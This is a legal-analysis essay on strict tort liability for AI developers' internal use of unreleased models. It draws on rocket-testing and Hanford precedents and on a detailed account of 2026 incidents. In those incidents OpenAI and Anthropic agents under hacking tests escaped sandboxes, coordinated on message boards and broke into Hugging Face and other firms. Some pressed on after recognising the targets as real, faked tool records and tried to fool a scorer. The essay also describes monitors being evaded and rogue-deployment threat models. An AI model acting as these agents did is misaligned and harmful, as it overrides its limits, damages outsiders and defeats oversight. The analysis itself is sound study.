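# Strict liability for frontier AI developers' internal and experimental use of unreleased models

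## How developers use models they have not released

Strict liability for internal use would make a company building frontier AI pay for the harm its unreleased models cause, even if it took every reasonable precaution. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. Few companies build them, and those usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An unreleased model is one that the developer has not made available to the public or to customers. It may be weeks from launch, or it may be an early version that will never be released. Developers run these models internally and increasingly use them for real work.

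Internal use is any running of a model by or for its developer without offering it to customers. It consists of internal deployment and experimental use. Internal deployment is regular use for the developer's own work, such as writing code or doing research. Experimental use is running a model to study, test or further train it. This includes evaluations and trials with autonomous agents, which are models that software allows to act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The line between internal deployment and experimental use is blurry in practice, since some engineers may use a model to fix bugs while their colleagues test whether it can break into a server.

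### Between training and release

Internal use begins while the model is still in training. A model starts as a vast set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets more or less at random. The developer then feeds it text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model reliably predicts which fragment of text comes next, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The baseline model can do nothing else. Much of its later skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. In early 2025 developers began to reveal that they were using reinforcement learning far more extensively than before, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.

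Some of these exercises give the model tools, such as a command line, web search, or control of a keyboard and mouse. The model is therefore already acting on a computer during training, and how much harm it can do depends on what that computer connects to. Ramakrishnan quotes a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic wrote that it did not use the very long or "real-world-facing" tasks that might plausibly teach a model to seek power.

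Developers test models during and after training to measure what they can do and how often they misbehave. Some tests are harmless, such as one that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and repeats with every new version of Claude, its family of models. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Other tests deliberately include hostile tasks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses frontier models, lists tasks in its *Progress Report* (2026) that range from working out how to mimic sunlight to hacking METR's own infrastructure.

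Staff start using a model once it is good enough, and Ramakrishnan identifies improving and automating AI research as the main goal. In an engineering example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time on the live jobs until it isolated the debugging flag at fault. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

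Research is only slightly further behind. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

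Developers also use models to check other models' work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the changes are merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer over old changes and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site. Claude now also writes most of the code, so much of this review is of code that Claude wrote.

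Developers release a model after some or all of this internal use. They may offer access through a website or programming interface that they control, let the public download the weights, or roll the model out in stages to selected users. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and predicts that companies will keep a growing number of models internal, possibly permanently. The paper cites the start-up Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. This plan implies that the company would not release any of the models it builds before then.

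### How much work the models do

Anthropic has published detailed numbers about its own use of AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because the measure counts lines and ignores quality. Stix and colleagues report that Google was using AI for a little over a quarter of its new code in 2024.

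In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It then graded them on a scale, proposed by the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. None of the measured work had reached the top grade.

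Claude also studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Readers have to take this grading on trust from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The only outside check on the self-reported figures so far comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were getting better at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers guessed that the use of AI explained much of the speedup. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. This evidence suggests that the direction of the self-reported figures is right and that Anthropic was not exaggerating. The size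 of the acceleration is less certain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks.

### Keeping a model inside

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting outside systems. It is usually a simulated computer that the operator can wipe after each run, so a model that deletes files or plants malicious code damages only a copy. Network limits restrict what the simulated computer can connect to. Cutting every connection is safest, but a model that writes software often has to download components, so operators tend to leave a narrow route open to approved addresses, and a model can get out through any flaw in that route.

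Developers use monitoring to catch what a sandbox fails to contain and to oversee work done outside any sandbox. A developer can run a hacking test in a sandbox, but it can't have a model repair a live computing cluster without giving the model access to the cluster. Internal deployment therefore relies on monitoring much more than experimental use does.

Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect and reviews the records afterwards. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that the company's real-time system blocked about 0.002% of them (one in 47,000), or more than 20,000 actions. The system that reviews the records flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of them go to a human reviewer. These figures give some idea of how busy the agents are, but not of how many dangerous actions both systems missed.

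The best evidence on how well this monitoring works comes from an experiment in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas today's models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, where a monitor can read it. With access to the notes, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This reassurance holds only as long as models keep reasoning in readable language.

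### What could go wrong

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", which covers experiments as well as daily work. They argued in April 2025 that such a system may well be riskier than the version released to the public. It may lack the safeguards that customers get, since researchers routinely experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, even a harmful one. It may also have permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as reading the company's code, running jobs on its computing clusters, or changing the software that trains its successor. And the company has less reason to invest in making it safe, because it loses no customers when an internal system fails. Stix and colleagues admitted that much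 of this was speculation, since almost nobody outside the companies knew what internal systems could do or access.

The 2026 paper *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that when a released system goes wrong, people notice and the company often fixes it, while internal use produces no such signals. The law has done little to fill this gap, because regulators have mostly tied developers' duties to a model's release.

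Stix and colleagues worried most about two scenarios. In the first, a company automates its own research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model gathers access and resources unnoticed until people can no longer control it. In the second, automated research speeds up out of public view, and the few people with access to the results gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

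It is hard to picture who would sue in either scenario, or for what damages. The cases that Stix and colleagues set aside in their footnotes are closer to what a court might see: a model that sabotages safety work, an employee who tampers with the next model's training to give it a hidden loyalty, or an outsider who steals the weights.

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them. METR notes in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, though some of the companies it assesses have given it access and computing credits. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also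 concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's findings about motive bear more directly on tort. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR's examples of overstepping include breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. This behavior falls short of the scheming that Stix and colleagues feared, but breaking into a stranger's server does the same damage whether the agent is trying to pass a test or gain power. Ramakrishnan's article mentions a first known case of a misaligned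 internal model escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble elsewhere.

Harm can reach other people by several routes:

- **The model acts on outside systems.** It breaks into a server, say, or sends malicious code to strangers. Ramakrishnan raises the possibility that developers might set internal models to trade on financial markets, in which case the losses would fall on other traders. A thief or a rogue employee who turns the model on outsiders belongs here too.
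- **The model harms people on site.** This is mostly a matter for the future, but less remote than it was. Researchers have already connected language models to robots and to equipment that carries out chemical syntheses, and developers are working on autonomous laboratories. A visitor to such a laboratory could get hurt without anything leaving the building.
- **The model's work goes into later products.** An internal model writes faulty code or spoils the training of its successor, and the damage appears only after release, perhaps to a customer who never knew that the earlier model existed.

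### The law in outline

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party, the claimant, can sue for compensation. In England and the United States, much of tort law is common law, built up by judges case by case, and courts can apply it to new technology without new legislation. Liability in tort usually requires negligence, meaning that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even after taking all reasonable care.

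Blasting is the usual example of strict liability. Suppose a contractor blasts rock to clear the way for a road, and the vibration cracks the walls of a nearby house. In negligence, the owner has to show what the contractor did wrong, such as using too large a charge or not surveying the ground. A contractor who did everything properly pays nothing. Under strict liability, the owner has to show only that the blasting cracked the walls. Most American courts apply strict liability to blasting, which they call an abnormally dangerous activity, because it is uncommon and stays highly risky no matter how carefully it is done. For the test, they look to the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of common-law rules, which courts often follow but don't have to.

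Most scholars who write about AI liability want a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and his first argument against strict liability concerns what customers do with a model. A model that teaches coding very well will sometimes teach a thief, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable for the theft merely because it released the model. This argument is much weaker when the developer has not released the model and is giving it the instructions itself.

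Whether strict liability fits internal use depends on three questions. The first is whether running an unreleased model counts as the developer's own dangerous activity, as blasting does for a contractor. The second is whether the harm must escape the developer's control, as the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* requires, which would exclude an injury inside the laboratory. The third is which losses a court can compensate, since a break-in by an AI agent may cause weeks of investigation and lost business without hurting anyone or physically damaging anything.

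## What happened in 2026 when models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and thought it had cut them off from the internet. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four smaller break-ins by Claude that also began in tests, the earliest in January. Some of OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts in May, during training and other research.

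### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks for an attack that uses the flaw. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to decide what safeguards the model needs. For these tests, it switches off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models to hack, because they would hide what the model can do.

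In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI let them investigate on its premises for six days. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a few staff used it.

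Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. The only system it could reach outside the sandbox was Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's network that fetched software packages for the agents. Artifactory could reach the internet, and all the agents used the same copy of it.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 of 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had trained the research model not to give up, which was the wrong response to tasks that had no solution.

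### Two months of warning signs

The agents had misused Artifactory before. On 12 May, in a training run, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

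Other research runs allowed limited web access, and agents abused that too. On 13 May, an agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents used six more exposed credentials to set up a repository and a small web application on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach.

In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over an Artifactory server. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and this time responders saw that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew of and told JFrog, which makes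 Artifactory. Testing resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the message board. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs should have prompted a response sooner. Anyone suing OpenAI for negligence would probably start with the decision of 27 June.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board on the rebuilt server to ask for help. More than 50 agents found it within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

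By 9 July agents had found another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the open internet. They took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The customer had left the program open to anyone online, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Modal says the agents never compromised its own platform.

On 10 July an agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning an agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

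More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. A few agents refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

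The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. On 13 July they altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

Hugging Face's customers were less affected. According to the company's technical timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. The agents also copied some private material into public datasets on the site, including a CyberGym archive that they had encrypted. OpenAI first announced that the agents had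 taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later found that they had reached only an internal database holding the five datasets, not its main database, according to the security firm SOC Prime in *Hugging Face Breach*.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the cost of this work. The attack caused no injuries or physical damage, so the company's loss appears to be mostly the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

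### When each company understood

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it cut the agents off. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but did not know whose system it was. It had first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then analyzed the logs on its own machines with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

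OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert went off inside OpenAI, whose agents had by then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

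OpenAI had therefore taken a week from the end of the attack to learn that its own agents were responsible. The company already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later ran its monitors over the old records and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind.

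### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first announcement. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out from published material how to produce the flag for any task. But the paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect a further check on whether they had used the intended flaw to get it. They could not pass that check honestly on an impossible task, so they looked for ways to fool it. They went to Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked.

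OpenAI's version of the test never included this check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

Wijk and colleagues have stronger evidence of the agents' motive than Hugging Face does, because they had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. OpenAI agreed in its August account that most agents already had the right flag and that guesses about the scorer kept them working on Hugging Face.

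The investigation had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of them. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. At least 96 transcripts contained tool records that the agents had faked, though the ones the investigators found were small tests. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the May events or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

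These limits leave some doubt about how many agents did what. They matter less for the main finding on motive, which rests on reasoning that recurs throughout the transcripts. Under either explanation, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three companies, the earliest in April. All three happened during tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

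The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was meant to attack had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude could not reach the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued the attack.

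Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It dismissed this concern partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

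An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic notified the three companies on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. The incident went undetected until August, as Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports, and Anthropic's first review had missed it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. Claude had gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of press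 coverage. Here too, a setup mistake had left internet access open.

Anthropic considers the three cases it found in July closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes how Claude got online, since it did not have to break out of anything. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew in all four runs that it had reached a real company and did not stop.

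Both developers paused some of their work. OpenAI shut down the research model and suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), temporarily halted training.

### Tests, training and ordinary work

The table lists each outside party that OpenAI's agents reached separately, because each would have its own claim. OpenAI calls one of them "Organization 1" and has not published its name. Anthropic has not named the companies that Claude broke into.

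| Who ran the model | Purpose | Whose systems | How the model got there | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training and other research | Accounts of Hugging Face users | Permitted web access and exposed credentials | Unauthorized repository and web application; no loss reported |
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | Hugging Face | Unknown flaws and exposed credentials | Stolen code, credentials and private data; cleanup cost not public |
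| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | A customer of Modal | Unknown flaw at OpenAI, then a program left open online | Unauthorized use as a base for attacks; cost not public |
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | A user account at "Organization 1" | Unknown flaw at OpenAI, then exposed credentials | Unauthorized use as storage; no wider harm found |
| Anthropic, January | Evaluation | Unnamed third party | Misconfiguration | Changed settings and exposed personal information; cost not public |
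| Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | Evaluation | Unnamed company | Misconfiguration | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data; cost not public |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | Evaluation | 15 systems, including a security company's | Misconfiguration | Stolen credentials and further intrusion at the security company; other losses not public |
| Anthropic (research model) | Evaluation | Unnamed company | Misconfiguration | Compromised web application; details not public |

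Seven of the eight rows are evaluations, and the other is training and related research. None is ordinary internal deployment. This is partly because developers running a hacking test tell the model to attack something and remove the filters that would stop it. Developers have also looked hardest at tests, and Anthropic's first search covered only those. Still, OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding work but not the ExploitGym runs, so the lack of known cases from everyday work is some evidence that they are rarer there.

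The list is probably incomplete. OpenAI also mentions two accounts that agents only read during the July incident and a few that agents accessed in other evaluations, but it doesn't name the services. Wijk and colleagues say other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards, and link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

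Anthropic's misconfigurations would be easier to present to a court as carelessness than the previously unknown server flaw in OpenAI's case. But OpenAI can't rely too heavily on the flaw having been unknown, because its agents had already used other flaws in the same server to get online in May and to take over the server in June. OpenAI had put the agents back to work on the server within two days of discovering the takeover.

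## Whether a developer that runs its own model is the one carrying on the activity

Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity falls on whoever carries on the activity. When blasting cracks a house, the contractor who set off the charge is strictly liable, but the company that sold the dynamite usually is not. This rule is an obstacle to proposals that would make AI developers strictly liable when someone else misuses a model they have released. A developer running its own unreleased model looks more like the contractor.

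### Why sellers usually escape

American courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that sell or distribute dangerous items. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a suit against a gun maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself", which excludes danger that comes from improper use. Comment g to section 20 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement agrees that the danger of guns lies in using them improperly, not in selling them. Ramakrishnan cites both, along with *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court ruled for an owner, holding that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when another person commits a crime with it.

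In these cases another person misuses the item, and the claimant can sue that person. When a developer runs its own model, there is usually no such person. OpenAI chose the hacking tasks in July 2026, switched off the filters, started the agents and could stop them. The developer therefore seems unable to use the seller's defense, and the claimant only has to show that the activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the loss.

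This inference appears to be new. Ramakrishnan warns that internal deployment may cause serious harm and that liability rules need to deter risks beyond commercial release. But in discussing abnormally dangerous activities, he treats releasing a model as the activity. He thinks strict liability for release "faces serious difficulties" under existing doctrine, and he does not ask whether the difficulty about sellers disappears when the developer keeps the model. The other main difficulty he raises, that dangerous capabilities will soon be common, would apply to internal use too.

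Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, gives the inference some indirect support by arguing that using certain AI tools may be abnormally dangerous. Her example is a tool that helps decide which patients get extra care and favors White patients over Black ones. Her concern is the tool's effect on the patients it assesses, so a developer testing its own model is a different case.

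A developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that its agents made their own choices, like the criminal who fires the gun. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can't shift liability onto it, and a blaster doesn't escape liability by showing that a rock flew in a direction nobody intended.

The seller's defense would still matter for some harm that begins with internal use. If a thief steals an unreleased model and attacks a hospital with it, the developer resembles the owner in *Bridges*. If an internal model writes faulty code for a product, the code does harm when customers run the product, and the developer is the product's seller.

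Whether a model has been released makes no difference to this reasoning. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model already on sale, but OpenAI was the one using it in the test. Likewise, an outside company that gets early access to an unreleased model and runs it for its own purposes would be the user.

### Companies that tested rockets

Courts have dealt with companies that ran dangerous technology themselves before a customer received it. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors Division*, decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey in 1962, the company was developing the engine for the X-15, a supersonic aircraft, under US government contracts. From the spring of 1958 it fired the engine on two test stands, the nearer about 3,500 feet from the center of a village. Some residents saw cracks open in their walls during the tests.

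The judges upheld an award of $25,605, the cost of repairing the homes. They were willing to assume that the company had taken great care and that its tests were of great public value. They reasoned that a business that does such work knows it may damage nearby property despite its precautions, so it should treat the damage as an operating expense. They struck out $75,000 in punitive damages because the company had tried in good faith to reduce the disturbance.

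The judges also counted it against the company that it kept testing after its neighbors complained. OpenAI's position is similar in that it resumed testing in July after its agents had taken over a server. But its warnings came from inside its own network, and no outsider had yet complained.

*Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co* (1967), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned a single test. In May 1962 Lockheed fired a solid-fuel rocket motor, reputedly the largest yet tested, for 132 seconds on land it had bought for the purpose. Eighty minutes later the water from a neighbor's well turned muddy, and a contractor found the well beyond repair. An appraiser valued the neighbor's ranch at $206,000 with the well and $60,000 without water.

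The trial judge ended the case for lack of evidence of negligence. The appeal judges agreed that there was no such evidence but sent the case back for trial because they considered the test ultrahazardous. Such tests were uncommon, and Lockheed had shown that it knew the risk by acquiring 9,100 acres and telling the neighbors that it needed their land too. The judges saw no reason for an innocent neighbor to bear the loss when Lockheed was testing for profit and could pass the cost on.

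Both companies argued that they should not be liable without negligence because they were working for the government, which claimed title to the rockets. Both courts refused to extend the government's immunity to a contractor. The New Jersey judges noted that there was no evidence that the government had chosen the site or the company's test methods, and that the company had raised the defense too late. The California judges went further and said Lockheed would be liable even if it had followed the government's specifications exactly.

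In *Pigott v. Boeing Company* (1970), the Supreme Court of Mississippi reached the opposite result. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn moon rocket and tested it for NASA. A couple who lived just outside the site's buffer zone said that the vibrations had damaged their house, and the court assumed they were right. It still held that Boeing was not liable to them without negligence, because Boeing was lawfully performing a public function for the government. The court did not decide whether rocket testing was ultrahazardous.

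The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. NASA owned the Mississippi site, built the test facilities, brought the rocket there and directed the tests, while Lockheed tested on its own land. But the courts also disagreed about the law, since the California judges would have held Lockheed liable even if the government had directed its tests. This disagreement hardly matters for a developer that tests its own model for its own purposes, as OpenAI did in July.

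### Plutonium at Hanford

Profit isn't essential to liability, though the rocket cases might suggest it is. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008) shows this. The US government built the Hanford plant in Washington State during the Second World War to make plutonium for atomic bombs. It persuaded DuPont to run the plant for one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946 on the understanding that it would earn no profit. The plant released radioactive iodine, which reached people mainly through milk from cows that had grazed nearby. More than two thousand residents sued, many claiming that the iodine had given them thyroid disease.

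In *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington ruled before trial that making plutonium at Hanford was abnormally dangerous, leaving the jury to decide only causation and damages. Six representative claimants went to trial, and two won awards of $227,508 and $317,251.

The companies appealed, arguing that their emissions had stayed within federally authorized levels and that they had been performing a public duty. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments and upheld strict liability under Washington law.

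General Electric did not have full control over the danger, because the Atomic Energy Commission refused its request to reduce emissions by letting the uranium cool for longer. But the company ran the plant, and that was enough to make it the one carrying on the activity. A developer would therefore probably not succeed by arguing that a customer's deadline had forced it to rush a test, or that a research model earned it no money.

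Hanford is also the closest of these cases to internal deployment, because DuPont and General Electric did the same dangerous work there every day for years, while the rocket companies were running tests.

The Hanford case is less helpful on work for the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court recognized a defense that lets a contractor share the government's immunity if it follows the specifications of a federal contract. The Ninth Circuit denied this defense to the Hanford companies because Congress had already set up a comprehensive scheme for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act, which also provides for the government to indemnify contractors. That reasoning would not apply to AI. The rocket judgments predate *Boyle*, so a developer that tested a model to a federal agency's specifications would have a stronger defense today than Lockheed had.

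### When someone else is involved

A developer that contracts out part of a test, as Anthropic did with Irregular, could try to rely on one part of *Smith*. Lockheed had sent contractors to restore the ranch's water supply, and they damaged a wall, some paving and other property. The court held that Lockheed was not liable for this damage because the contractors were independent.

But that was ordinary repair work, and courts treat dangerous work differently. The California judges cited a 1927 decision on blasting, *Asheville Construction v. Southern Railway*, which held both the contractor and the subcontractor liable. Henson cites a 1994 article by Stephen Evans on using the same doctrine against companies that outsource dangerous manufacturing. Anthropic ran the model and benefited from the results, while Irregular ran the environment that should have contained it. A court could reasonably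 find that both were carrying on the activity, in which case the claimant would not have to choose between them.

Renting the computers should make less difference. Several frontier developers work closely with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, as Ramakrishnan notes, and a model may run on machines that the developer doesn't own. DuPont and General Electric didn't own Hanford either. The cloud company is more like a landlord, and the Supreme Court of California, in a dispute over a leased airport, called it a well-known rule that a landlord isn't liable for the injurious acts of a tenant who leased the land for a lawful purpose. The comparison would be weaker if the cloud company also managed the sandbox or decided which outside addresses the model could reach.

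A claimant would do worst against a US government institute. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for torts, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from military planes, that the Act does not allow strict liability claims for ultrahazardous activities. The claimant would therefore have to prove negligence and get past the Act's exception for discretionary functions, which covers the government's policy choices.

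That exception has limits. In *Pigott v. United States* (1971), the Mississippi couple who had lost to Boeing sued the government over the same rocket tests. The Fifth Circuit held that the exception did not protect the choice of day, hour and amount of thrust. Choosing when to run a hacking test, and for how long, looks similar. The couple still had to prove that the tests had damaged their house. The trial judge had found no proof of this, and the Fifth Circuit told him to reconsider the evidence.

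*Laird* came eight months later. Together with the decision in favor of Boeing, it meant that a neighbor of the Mississippi site could not recover from either the contractor or the government without proving negligence. An AI developer could be protected in the same way if its staff ran a model at a federal institute under the institute's direction. If the institute ran the model itself, the developer would only have supplied it and could rely on the seller's defense. None of this governs a claim against the UK's AI Security Institute, because the Federal Tort Claims Act covers only the US government.

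### One experiment or a wider activity

Strict liability attaches to an activity, so a developer may object that one test is only an act within the ordinary business of AI research. *Smith* is the best answer to this objection because the judges treated a single firing as ultrahazardous. They relied on an earlier California case, *Luthringer v. Moore*, where the court held someone who fumigated a building with hydrocyanic gas strictly liable to a person in the building next door. Neither court required a long series of dangerous acts.

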